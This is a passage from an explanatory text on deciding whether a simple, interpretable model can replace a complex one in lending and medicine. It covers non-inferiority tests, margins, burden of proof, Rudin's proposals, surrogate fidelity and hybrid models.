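The chances in the fifth row come from the exact McNemar test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss. Someone who used only this test would reject A and accept B. The non-inferiority test gives the opposite result. A is almost certainly a little worse than the complex model, but by less than the bank cares about. B may be no worse, or worse by more than the bank can accept. Tomek and colleagues describe results like A's as real differences that may be too small to matter.

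The standard errors differ because the proxies differ in fidelity. A agrees with the complex model on 94.4% of loans, so relatively few cases can change the gap. If two proxies are equally accurate, a bank needs fewer test cases to show that the gap is small enough for the more faithful one, which is another reason to try a surrogate. The analyst also has to use the paired results. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 0.51 points for either proxy, and A would fail with an upper bound of 1.44.

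A only just passes. With a stricter 97.5% bound, its upper bound would be 1.06 points and it would fail. It could also fail if the loans were not independent. Hong and colleagues show that ignoring repeated measurements from the same person can make results look much more certain than they are. Suppose the 10,000 loans came from 5,000 borrowers with two loans each, and each model did equally well on both of a borrower's loans. The bank would then have only 5,000 independent results, and A's upper bound would rise to 1.15 points.

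The bank can avoid such close calls by planning the size of the test. To give a proxy an 80% chance of passing, it needs roughly

*n* = 6.18 × (disagreement − gap²) / (Δ − gap)²

test cases, using estimates from a small pilot. If the true gap is 0.6 points, this comes to about 21,600 loans for A and 79,600 for B. With 10,000 loans, A had only about a 52% chance of passing.

Passing overall also doesn't show that a simpler model passes for every group. In the earlier breakdown by credit history, A was 16 points less accurate for the 500 borrowers with short histories, with a 90% interval of 12.6 to 19.4 points, so it clearly fails for them. But a model can rarely pass in a small group when the margin is one point. Even if A had no gap in this group and disagreed with the complex model as rarely as it does overall, the interval's upper bound would be 1.7 points. For small groups, the bank has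 to collect more cases or justify a wider margin in advance.

### A cardiovascular screening audit

In September 2026, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues applied this method to a much larger dataset in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a 2022 national telephone survey of Americans' health. The task was to identify which of 442,067 respondents had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack, as 5.7% said they had. They compared an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with nine other models by AUC, and fixed a margin of 0.005 before calculating any results.

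They first examined leakage. Published models for this survey tend to report an AUC of about 0.89, and all ten models reached that level with the full set of 39 inputs. But two of the inputs were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, which a patient may well have received because of the heart attack. Removing these two lowered every model's AUC by 0.049 to 0.051. These are some of the scores:

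| Model | AUC, 39 inputs | AUC, 37 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Leakage therefore hardly affected the gap between the EBM and the best model, which was 0.0006 with the two inputs and 0.0010 without them. But it made every model look far more useful for screening than it was. Removing the two inputs lowered performance about fifty times as much as choosing the EBM over TabICL.

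After correction for multiple comparisons, the EBM was non-inferior to all nine other models on every set of inputs. With 37 inputs, it was also equivalent to all of them except TabPFN v2, a foundation model that the researchers gave samples of only 10,000 rows at a time. TabPFN v2 trailed the EBM by 0.0042, with a 90% interval from 0.0031 to 0.0053, so the EBM may have been better by more than the margin. As with proxies A and B, comparisons were more precise when the models' predictions agreed more closely. The tree-based models' predictions had correlations of 0.986 to 0.991 with the EBM's, while the foundation models' had correlations of only 0.83, which increased the standard errors in those comparisons.

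The models differed much more in speed. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor, plus 3.5 seconds to load its training data. That difference matters for repeatedly screening a whole country, but TabICL's scoring time averages only about 13 milliseconds per person, which would not matter to a doctor with one patient. The researchers ran TabICL with its default settings, so a specialist could probably speed it up.

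The researchers gave three reasons for the margin of 0.005. It was below any difference they thought could plausibly matter, about a tenth of the leakage effect, and of the same order as the variation between random splits of the data. Only the first reason concerns the loss to patients, and they gave no calculation to support it. The margin is also wider than the whole range of scores with 37 inputs, from 0.8395 to 0.8440. Plain logistic regression trails TabICL by only 0.0035. The researchers made the EBM the reference for every comparison, so they did not test whether logistic regression is non-inferior to the best model. Someone who wants the simplest adequate model should run that test before settling on an EBM.

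The study has other limits. Respondents reported their own diagnoses, and people who died of a heart attack could not answer. The models therefore identify survivors rather than predict future heart attacks. When the researchers applied the unchanged models to 430,755 respondents from 2023, AUC fell by less than 0.002, but those data came from the same survey in the same country. The researchers kept their plan in version-controlled files and did not register it with an outside body. One of them checked that the EBM's curves were medically plausible, but they did not test whether doctors could follow a model with 37 inputs and terms for pairs of inputs. The foundation models they used were older than those now leading the public leaderboards.

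Non-inferiority on average did not make the EBM safe to use. At a cut-off meant to catch 85% of all cases, it detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Switching to XGBoost would not have helped, because its difference between the sexes was practically the same. Editing the EBM's curves for sex and adjusting its baseline for each sex reduced the difference to about one percentage point. But using a separate cut-off for each sex reduced it just as much, and that works with any model.

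### Other ways to decide

A Bayesian analyst calculates the probability that the true gap lies in a region of practical equivalence, such as between −1 and 1 point. If the analyst starts with no particular expectation about the gap, this probability is about 95% for A and 81% for B. Many managers will find "an 81% chance that the loss is negligible" more useful than "non-inferiority not shown". The probability still depends on the margin and on what the analyst assumed about the gap before the test.

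A hospital with few patients has to estimate the gap by cross-validation. The training sets overlap, so the gaps measured in different rounds are not independent, and the ordinary standard error is too small. A widely used correction replaces 1/*k* in the variance formula, for *k* rounds, with 1/*k* plus the ratio of test cases to training cases. With five rounds, this changes 1/5 to 1/5 + 1/4 and makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. Suppose the average gap is 0.5 points and the uncorrected standard error is 0.2. The upper bound, calculated to allow for having only five rounds, rises from 0.93 to 1.14 points, so a proxy that seemed to meet a one-point margin fails. The correction is approximate because it was designed for repeated random splits.

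Under the one-standard-error rule, from the 1984 book on CART, the analyst picks the simplest model whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. The rule is convenient for choosing the size of a tree but poor for deciding whether to replace a model, because its tolerance depends on the amount of data and not on costs. For a model with 15% error, one standard error is about 1.1 points with 1,000 cases and 0.1 points with 100,000, so a proxy with a gap of 0.6 points would be accepted on the smaller dataset but rejected on the larger.

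*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin the data would support, 0.99 points for A and 1.35 for B, instead of choosing one. This is a good way to publish a comparison because readers with different costs can each apply their own margin, but the bank still has to choose a margin before it acts.

### Who bears the burden of proof

The non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the proxy, and B fails to meet it. Molnar and colleagues put the burden on the complex model, which they would favour only if its gain is both significant and relevant. Under their rule, B replaces the complex model because the gain over B is not significant, and A replaces it because the gain over A, though significant, is smaller than the margin. The choice of which model bears the burden therefore changes the outcome only for B.

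A bank that cared only about average cost would choose the model with the lower expected cost, without putting the burden of proof on either side. With errors at $500 each, a gap of 0.6 points costs $30,000 a year, while comprehensibility saves $50,000. On the best estimate, then, switching to either proxy gains the bank $20,000 a year. Requiring 95% confidence before switching makes sense only if the bank has reason to think that switching by mistake would be worse than keeping the complex model by mistake.

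The burden of proof may fall on the proxy if the complex model is already running and has a good record. Switching to the proxy, B, would change the predictions for 2,060 of the 10,000 borrowers, and a bank that later found B too weak would have to change them again. Drug trials put the burden on the new treatment for a similar reason, because doctors already know that the old one works.

This reason doesn't apply if the bank is choosing its first model, because the complex model has no track record yet. There are then good arguments for requiring evidence that the complex model is worth using. Some of the harm from a model that nobody can check falls on applicants, who have no say in choosing it. A complex model also needs more evidence before people can trust it as much as a simple one. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic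 Devices* (2023) notes that opaque models typically require larger and more representative datasets for validation than interpretable ones, partly because a neural network can memorize a small dataset even if its labels are random.

Either rule gives someone a reason to run a test that is too small. In the 200-loan example, there were too few loans to meet the burden of proof either way. If the burden is on the proxy, a manager who wants to keep the complex model can do so by testing on only 200 loans. If it is on the complex model, a manager who prefers the proxy can use the same test to adopt a model that may be 7 points worse. Whoever sets the burden of proof should therefore also set a minimum number of test cases.

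Small losses in accuracy can add up over repeated replacements. If a bank replaces its model three times, and each new model is 0.9 points less accurate than the one before, every switch could pass a test with a one-point margin while the total loss reached 2.7 points. The bank can prevent this by comparing each new proxy with both the model in use and the best model it has ever had, retrained on current data.

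### Rudin's two proposals

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin suggests two ways to write the burden of proof into law. The stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A company that sold a black box anyway could be guilty of a form of false advertising. The weaker proposal would let organizations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers and the public could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth it.

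Rudin is responding to vendors' incentives. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could use a free list of three rules instead, as they could in place of COMPAS. The company also suffers little from mistakes. If someone enters the wrong data in a complicated risk score, a prisoner may serve years too long while the score's owner is unaffected. Rudin counts models that are merely secret as black boxes, so her ban would also cover a simple scorecard that a company refused to publish.

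She acknowledges that companies might stop developing models that would benefit society if the ban applied too broadly. She proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, which she thinks would appeal to academics and charitable foundations. That may work for a recidivism score that many courts can share, but it is harder to see who would pay for a model that only one bank can use.

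The ban also depends on what "same performance" and "exists" mean. Without a set margin, a vendor could defend a black box that is only 0.01 points better. A vendor also cannot prove that no good interpretable model exists, since even a program such as CORELS proves only that its rule list is the best one built from the conditions it is given. A workable ban would need an official margin, and it could apply only where someone has already built and tested a competing interpretable model.

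Under the reporting duty, a vendor would have to build a model that competes with its own product, which gives it a reason to build a weak one. Rudin expects fear of criticism to keep vendors honest. This is plausible where outsiders have the data, as they did for COMPAS in Broward County, but few outsiders can check a bank's claims about its private loan records. An independent examiner could withhold some test cases and require evidence that the vendor had tuned both models. Even with an examiner, the reporting duty is much easier to implement than the ban, because nobody has to agree on a margin first.

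Vendors also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed, because improving a credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. That is a high standard for a model built on correlations. The five-line scorecard at the start adds a point for having eight or more open credit lines and loans, so an applicant with exactly eight could remove that point by closing an unused card, without becoming any more likely to repay.

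### What authorities ask

In *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), the European Banking Authority recommends that banks avoid complexity unless a "significant improvement in the predictive capacities" justifies it. The recommendation covers the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against loan losses. The report also advises banks to leave out inputs that add no significant information, and to avoid unstructured data such as text if conventional data predict about as well. It found that some banks use or plan to use machine learning to build challengers, which are models they run only to check the official one. A bank can compare the two to learn how much accuracy it loses with a simple model, without using the complex model for any decision.

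The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has since gone further. In its June 2026 guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects banks to justify a model's complexity by weighing it against the gain in performance and other benefits, such as more efficient decisions, and a bank's internal validators have to challenge that justification. The ECB also expects each bank's policy on overruling its models to treat excessive overrides as a strong reason to question a machine-learning model's design, especially its complexity. Logistic regression does not count as machine learning under the guide, so a bank that uses it avoids these duties, as well as the yearly review of explanation tools that the ECB expects for machine-learning models. The bank can count this avoided work when it calculates its margin.

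Neither authority sets a numerical margin or says what test a bank should use. The word "significant" in the EBA's recommendation could mean statistically significant or large enough to matter. On the first reading, a bank with enough loans could justify almost any complex model. The ECB's wording fits the second reading better, because a bank can weigh complexity against a performance gain only if it knows its size.

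The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. The Act doesn't require a comparison with a simpler model, so a bank could try to comply by adding explanations to its boosted trees. Rudin criticizes the EU's earlier data-protection law on similar grounds. In her view, it requires only an explanation and leaves unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate.

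The Act may also affect models outside its direct scope. In 2023, the EBA argued in comments on a draft that the Act should not apply directly to models for calculating capital. But banks have to use the same internal ratings when they approve loans, so the EBA expected the Act's requirements for lending models to influence the capital models too.

### A decision table

The table uses the 90% interval for the gap, whose upper end is the one-sided 95% bound. It assumes a margin of one point, a fair proxy, and a test large enough to give a good proxy a reasonable chance of passing.

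| Result | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The interval is below the margin overall and in every group chosen beforehand, and users can follow the proxy | Proxy A, if no group fails: 0.21 to 0.99 | Replace the complex model |
| The interval is below the margin overall but above it for one group | Proxy A for borrowers with short histories: 12.6 to 19.4 | Do not use the proxy for that group; improve it and test it on fresh cases |
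| The interval includes the margin | Proxy B: −0.15 to 1.35 | Test on more cases; if the decision cannot wait, keep a complex model that has a good record, but prefer the proxy if neither model is in use yet |
| The interval is above the margin | A proxy with a gap of 2.5 to 3.5 | Improve the proxy, or keep the complex model and stop presenting the proxy as an explanation of it |
| The proxy passes, but users cannot follow it | An additive model with hundreds of pair terms | Build a simpler proxy and repeat the test, since this one offers little that the complex model lacks |

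## When the proxy is clearly weaker

Sometimes the best proxy an analyst can build is still much less accurate than the complex model. Suppose a bank's best proxy is a scorecard, and the bank tests both models on 1,000 past loans. The complex model is right on 900 and the scorecard on 780. A gap of 12 percentage points is too wide for the scorecard to replace the complex model, but the bank might still hope to use the scorecard to explain the complex model's predictions.

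The two models must disagree on at least 120 loans, because they can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. They will probably disagree on more. If the scorecard alone is right on 30 loans, the complex model alone must be right on 150:

| | Scorecard right | Scorecard wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model right | 750 | 150 | 900 |
| Complex model wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

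Those 150 loans are the bank's reason for keeping the complex model, and the scorecard can't explain the model's prediction on any of them. If the complex model flags a borrower who later defaults, but the scorecard rates her low-risk, her scorecard points support the opposite prediction. The scorecard matches the complex model's correct predictions only on the other 750 loans, which the bank could have predicted correctly without the complex model.

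The scorecard is also a poor guide to the complex model's mistakes. The scorecard makes 220 errors and the complex model makes 100, but only 70 are common to both. An auditor who studied the scorecard to find the complex model's weaknesses would see 150 errors that the complex model doesn't make, and would miss 30 of the complex model's errors.

Fidelity here is 82%. Training a surrogate on the complex model's predictions might raise it, but a surrogate that is still only 78% accurate can't have a fidelity above 88%.

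### Does an explanation have to be exact?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that even a close approximation of a black box is a bad explanation of it. An approximation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary, and any other approximation gives some wrong explanations. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so users can't trust the explanations and therefore can't trust the black box either.

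The claim about perfect explanations is the extreme case of the replacement rule. It holds for any proxy that covers every case, but not for an explanation that covers only some. For example, a rule might describe exactly how a model treats borrowers under 25, but the bank would still need the model for everyone else.

The claim about imperfect explanations is less convincing, because the bank has both models' predictions for every applicant and can withhold the surrogate's reasons whenever the two differ. Some applicants then get no explanation, which is better than a false one.

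How much the surrogate's disagreements with the complex model matter depends on which applicants they affect. Suppose the complex model refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the surrogate disagrees with it on 1,000, half of whom are among the refused. The surrogate has 90% fidelity overall but reproduces only 75% of the refusals, leaving the bank with no reasons to give 500 refused applicants. Applicants mostly want reasons when they are refused, so this surrogate isn't good enough for writing refusal letters, though it could still give a manager a rough idea of which inputs matter.

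The last step in Rudin's argument, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, is the weakest. Tests on unseen loans can show that a model predicts well, and that evidence still holds if the explanation is bad, though the bank doesn't get the further assurance it wanted. Rudin is right, however, that if something goes wrong, staff have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

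An interpretable model's explanation is the model itself, so fidelity isn't a problem, but the explanation can still contain irrelevant conditions. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that even decision trees can give highly redundant explanations. Suppose a tree first refuses everyone with an earlier delinquency, then refuses anyone else who uses more than 80% of their credit. For an applicant with no delinquencies who uses 90%, the path through the tree is "no earlier delinquency, credit use above 80%". The first condition is irrelevant, because the tree would also have refused her if she had a delinquency.

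### Agreement for different reasons

Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons, so a surrogate can mislead even where it agrees with the complex model. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use and whose formula is secret.

ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the COMPAS scores of defendants in Florida to separate the effect of race from those of criminal history, later offences, age and sex. It reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a score predicting a future crime, and 77% more likely to get one predicting a violent crime. The company that sells COMPAS disputed the analysis. According to the ProPublica article, none of the 137 questions behind the scores is about race.

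Rudin thinks ProPublica mistook its own model's inputs for those of COMPAS. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's model was also linear, while COMPAS seems not to be.

An invented example shows how far this can go. A black box gives 8 points to anyone under 30 and 2 points to everyone else. In the available data, half of group A are aged 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. An analyst who fits a linear surrogate with age and group as inputs gets

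score = 2 + 0.15 × (40 − age) + 3 if the person is in group A.

| Person | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, aged 20 | 8 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 |
| Group A, aged 60 | 2 | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 |
| Group B, aged 40 | 2 | 2 |

The surrogate matches the black box perfectly for everyone in the data. It appears to show that belonging to group A adds 3 points, but the black box doesn't use group at all. The two models differ only for people unlike those in the data, such as a 20-year-old in group B, who gets 8 points from the black box and 5 from the surrogate. Real groups overlap in age much more than these, which makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it.

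ProPublica's model therefore doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Rudin says only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, which doesn't establish that race has no effect on the scores. Nobody outside the company can check. A score can also put a group at a disadvantage without using race as an input. For example, one of the 137 COMPAS questions asks whether a parent was ever in jail or prison.

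Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. On that reading, the 45% describes a pattern in the scores that deserves investigation, but not how COMPAS works. Anyone who can run a black box can test it more directly by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and checking whether the score changes. In the invented example, changing a person's group would not change the black box's score.

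A company could also exploit this weakness. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) imagine a bank that lends to elves but never to ogres. A regulator requires the bank to publish a surrogate decision tree and limits the number of levels to keep the tree readable. CART builds the tree, starting with the question that leaves the purest groups, as measured by Gini impurity, which is 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² for a group in which a share *p* of applicants are approved.

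Suppose the bank approves only well-paid elves. Write *e* for the share of applicants who are elves and *s* for the share who are well paid, and assume that pay doesn't depend on species. The average impurity after each possible first question is

asking about species: 2*es*(1 − *s*),

asking about salary: 2*es*(1 − *e*).

CART chooses the split with the lower figure, so it splits on salary first whenever there are more elves than well-paid applicants. With 900 elves, 100 ogres and half of each species well paid, the figures are 0.45 for species and 0.09 for salary. A tree limited to one split therefore approves everyone who is well paid, regardless of species. It agrees with the bank on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, which is 95% fidelity. The other 50 are all well-paid ogres, whom the bank refused because they are ogres, so the surrogate hides a total ban on ogres.

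A second level would reveal the ban, but the bank can push the split on species further down by adding other requirements that fewer applicants meet. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that, if the inputs are independent, CART splits on them in order, starting with the input for which the fewest applicants have the favourable value.

They also consider a regulator who chooses the applicants for the test. If a share *x* of these applicants are ogres and the bank uses *k* inputs, the bank can approve up to (1 − *x*)ᵏ of applicants and still keep species at the bottom of the tree. With 30% ogres and four inputs, the limit is 24%.

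Partial discrimination is easier to hide. In another of the paper's scenarios, the bank approves everyone with a high salary, refuses everyone with a low one, and approves only elves in between. If there are as many elves as ogres, up to half of all applicants can have a middling salary without the tree splitting on species first. The bank could then refuse half of all ogres because of their species, while species would look like a minor factor in the tree.

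These proofs assume independent inputs and very simple approval rules. A full tree would also contain the question about species, so the tree hides the discrimination only if the regulator cuts it short or readers ignore its lower levels. Comparing approval rates exposes a total ban immediately, since 450 of 900 elves got loans and none of the 100 ogres did. Measuring fidelity separately for each group also exposes it, because the one-question tree matches the model on every elf but only half of the ogres. Partial discrimination is harder to prove from approval rates, which can differ between groups for other reasons.

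### What an inexact model can still teach

Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas model treats molecules as infinitely small and assumes they never collide, but it helps explain how gases behave. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez asks whether a very simple surrogate, such as a short rule list, can help people understand a complex model in the same way.

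He finds the analogy between toy models in physics and surrogates imperfect, because a toy model describes the world, as a full theory does, whereas a surrogate describes another model. Scientists may simplify because the full calculation is too hard for now, and hope to restore the details later, but restoring all the details to a surrogate would just recreate the complex model. Scientists may also simplify to isolate a phenomenon's true causes. A surrogate doesn't do this, because several equally accurate surrogates can use different inputs.

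Páez concludes that a surrogate is valuable for what it lets people do. People understand the complex model if they can use it successfully and work out what it would predict if the inputs were different. He says a useful surrogate must approximate the complex model's performance reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it.

Páez's main example is a decision tree extracted from a random forest that classifies patients as high or low risk for diabetes. The tree performed worse than the forest. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to see how changes in cholesterol and smoking together affect their classification, although he accepts that it shows correlations, not causes.

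This is a good reply to the claim that only a perfect explanation has any value, but it gives little support to a much weaker proxy. Páez doesn't define "a reasonable degree", and a scorecard that gets the complex model's prediction wrong for 18% of borrowers will often mislead people about what would happen if their records changed. The diabetes study also tested only whether people could read the tree, without checking whether they could predict the forest's output. A bank that wants to rely on Páez's argument should show people the surrogate, give them altered applications, and count how often they correctly predict the complex model's decision. The ideal gas model is useful partly because physicists know when it fails, such as at high pressure, and people who use a surrogate need to know the same about it.

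One way to set limits is to explain only a small region at a time. A local surrogate is a simple model fitted around a single case. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the usual method:

1. Generate artificial cases similar to the one in question, for example within a fixed distance of it.
2. Record the complex model's prediction for each.
3. If desired, give more weight to the closest cases.
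4. Fit a simple model, such as a short linear formula, to those predictions.

A surrogate's coverage is the size of the region where it approximates the complex model. A curved boundary looks almost straight close up, so a simple model can have higher fidelity if it covers a smaller region. But a bank that relied on local surrogates would need a new one for each applicant, and none of them would describe its lending as a whole.

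The explanation can also change with the size of the region. In one experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted logistic regressions around one case in artificial data that a neural network had learned to classify. The weight on one input was positive with the largest region but negative with smaller ones.

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 20% risk of default at age 20, 10% at 40 and 30% at 80, with straight lines in between. For a 35-year-old, a surrogate covering ages 30 to 40 shows risk falling by half a point a year, while one covering ages 20 to 80 shows it rising. The narrow surrogate is right about small changes near 35 but would be badly wrong about a 70-year-old. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore recommend looking at a range of regions instead of trusting one. Anyone giving a local explanation should at least state which cases it covers.

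A weak proxy also gives the bank a baseline for measuring what the complex model adds. If 700 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, approving everyone would have been right 700 times. The scorecard adds 80 correct predictions to that, and the complex model adds 200. The five-line scorecard therefore provides 40% of the complex model's improvement, and the extra complexity provides the other 120 correct predictions.

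The cases where the models disagree can also show where the complex model does better. Suppose that self-employed borrowers received only 200 of the 1,000 loans, but 90 of the 150 that only the complex model predicted correctly. A pattern this strong is unlikely to be chance, and the scorecard probably handles irregular income badly.

### Improving the proxy

The bank can use such a pattern to build a better proxy, for instance by adding an input for how much a borrower's income varies or a term that combines employment with savings. If the new scorecard gets 75 of those 90 loans right and makes no new mistakes elsewhere, its accuracy rises from 78% to 85.5%. That improvement counts only if it also appears on fresh cases when the complex model has the new input too.

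The proxy may stop being readable before it becomes accurate enough. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) predicted delinquency from a survey of 4,023 young people's exposure to violence. A linear model was 90.9% accurate, slightly better than the best complex model at 90.4%. But it had 303 non-zero weights, and Wang and Lin describe it as practically a black box. The readable models were at most 88.6% accurate.

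Sometimes no readable model is good enough, as with most image recognition. The bank should therefore decide in advance how long to look for one, because at some point further searching will take more effort than a readable model would be worth.

### Keeping the complex model without the explanation

If the extra accuracy is worth having, the bank can keep the complex model and stop using the scorecard to explain it. The bank can still publish the complex model's test results and describe general trends in its predictions, but the reasons it gives for individual refusals need to come from the complex model itself.

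Many popular explanation tools don't guarantee that an explanation rules out the opposite decision. Marques-Silva mentions an explanation of a refused loan that was equally consistent with an approved one. If a bank tells a refused applicant "your income is below $30,000" but the model approves other people with incomes below that, the applicant hasn't learned why they were refused.

Some methods use logic to give stronger guarantees. When a model refuses an applicant, one kind finds a set of the applicant's inputs that is enough to force the refusal, whatever values the other inputs take. Another finds what would have to change for the decision to be different. These methods are fast for some types of model, including decision trees, and researchers have made them practical for random forests. The explanations can be too long, so some versions shorten them by accepting a small chance that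 the stated reasons don't settle the decision.

Without the proxy, staff may also find it harder to tell whether the model already accounts for something they know. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, which ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider the seriousness alongside the score, but she suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. If they assume it is already included, they may give it too little weight. A bank can reduce this risk by publishing a list of the model's inputs, even if it can't explain how the model combines them.

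The option can also fail because staff who have used a scorecard for years may keep quoting its points in refusal letters out of habit, even after the bank has officially stopped treating it as an explanation. The bank should check a sample of letters against the complex model.

### Letting the simple model handle some of the cases

The bank can use the scorecard for some loans and the complex model for others. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 loans in the example are straightforward, and each model is right on 560 of them. On the other 400, the complex model is right on 340 and the scorecard on 220. If the bank uses the scorecard for the 600 and the complex model for the 400, it gets 900 loans right, as many as with the complex model alone, and staff can follow 60% of the decisions.

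Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, compares this to a hospital where a resident or nurse diagnoses patients with textbook symptoms and experienced doctors see the rest. The simple model makes the decisions it explains, so its explanations have perfect fidelity.

Wang and Lin call such a combination a hybrid model, and the share of cases that the simple part decides its transparency. In one version, the simple part consists of rules. A case that meets any positive rule gets a yes. Otherwise, a case that meets any negative rule gets a no. All remaining cases go to the complex model. A search program adds and removes rules to minimize

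error + α₁ × (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ × transparency,

where error is the error rate of the whole hybrid. With α₁ = 0.005 and α₂ = 0.05, a rule with two conditions costs 0.010, and it earns 0.015 if it takes over 30% of the cases. It is worth adding if it raises the error by less than half a percentage point. The program needs only the complex model's predictions and the recorded outcomes, so a vendor can keep the complex model's workings secret.

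In the other version, the simple part is a linear score with two cut-offs. Cases above the upper cut-off get a yes, cases below the lower one get a no, and the complex model decides the rest. Moving the cut-offs closer together lets the linear score decide more cases.

By varying these settings, Wang and Lin drew what they call an efficient frontier, which shows the accuracy available at each level of transparency. The complex model is at one end, with a transparency of zero, and a fully interpretable model is at the other. These are their results on four tabular datasets, leaving out the linear model with 303 weights:

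| Task | Best complex model | Best readable model | Accuracy as the simple part takes more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | 86.2% | 85.0% | Almost flat until it handles about half |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | Rises slightly until about 80%, then drops quickly |
| Accepting a coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | Falls steadily |
| Police frisks in New York | 70.2% | 67.9% | Falls steadily |

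On the delinquency data, two rules with seven conditions between them decided 80% of cases, and the hybrid was 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.4% for XGBoost alone. The test set had only about 800 people, so the hybrid's lead amounts to one or two of them. This suggests that simple rules could take over most cases with little or no loss of accuracy. That isn't always possible. On the coupon data, the simple models were almost 10 points behind, and each increase in transparency reduced accuracy.

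In the income results, one hybrid used two rules to decide 71.6% of cases and was 85.0% accurate. An ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves was just as accurate and decided every case. The hybrid's rules are shorter, but the tree is fully transparent to anyone who can read it. A bank should therefore compare any hybrid with the best fully interpretable model as well as with the complex one.

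Wang and Lin's search has random steps, which makes it hard to get a chosen level of transparency, the share of cases decided by the rules. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* solves this by adapting CORELS, which finds provably optimal rule lists. The user sets a minimum transparency, such as 70%, and the program finds the rule list that meets it with the best balance of accuracy and length. On data about income and employment, hybrids with about 70% transparency performed as well as the complex models alone. On the COMPAS data, one hybrid used three rules to decide 42.7% of cases and was more accurate than a random forest alone, possibly because the simple rules were less prone to overfitting.

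The bank can train the complex model first and use rules to correct some of its mistakes, or it can find the rules first and train the complex model to concentrate on the cases they don't cover.

A hybrid can have high transparency even if its rules miss the decisions that most need explaining. Both rules in the income hybrid predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the complex model. If a bank's rules only approved applicants, the bank could explain 70% of its decisions but none of its refusals. It should therefore require the rules to cover a minimum share of refusals as well as a minimum share of all cases.

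The complex model also still handles the unusual cases, which are often the ones that most need checking. People with short or irregular credit records may all be judged by the opaque part, while everyone else gets a clear reason. The bank has to maintain both parts, and a rule that was safe when adopted can become inaccurate as borrowers change.

A hybrid is easier to test than a full replacement because it can differ from the complex model only on the cases the simple model decides. Suppose that, among the 600 straightforward loans, only the simple model is right on 10 and only the complex model is right on another 10. The hybrid then disagrees with the complex model on 20 of the 1,000 loans. The accuracy gap is zero, with a standard error of 0.45 points and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.74 points. The hybrid would meet a one-point margin with 1,000 test loans, provided the bank used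 other data to choose which loans the simple model decides.

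## Applying the rule to large neural networks

A bank can choose between a scorecard and boosted trees because both do the same job. A general language model answers questions, translates and writes code by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and no scorecard, tree or generalized additive model comes close to doing all of this. The bank therefore can't replace the whole model with one its staff can understand, but it can still look for a simple replacement for each job it gives the model.

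### Narrow tasks

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort customers' messages into complaints and everything else. It could instead use a logistic regression that adds up weights for 50 words and phrases, such as +1.2 for "still waiting" and −0.8 for "thank you". The bank tests both on 4,000 messages labelled by its staff. The language model is right on 95% and the regression on 94%, and exactly one of them is right on 4% of messages. The gap of 1 point has a standard error of 0.32 points and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.52 points. If the bank had set a margin of 2 points, it could use the regression for sorting and keep the language model for drafting replies.

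The word list has to stay short enough for staff to follow. Building it also requires labelled messages, whereas a language model can often work from a written instruction. The bank could train the word list on extra messages labelled by the language model. The bank should also test the list on later messages, because customers will complain about new products in words that aren't on it.

Simple models can perform about as well as very large networks on narrow tasks, as the additive model did in the 2025 gene-activity study described earlier.

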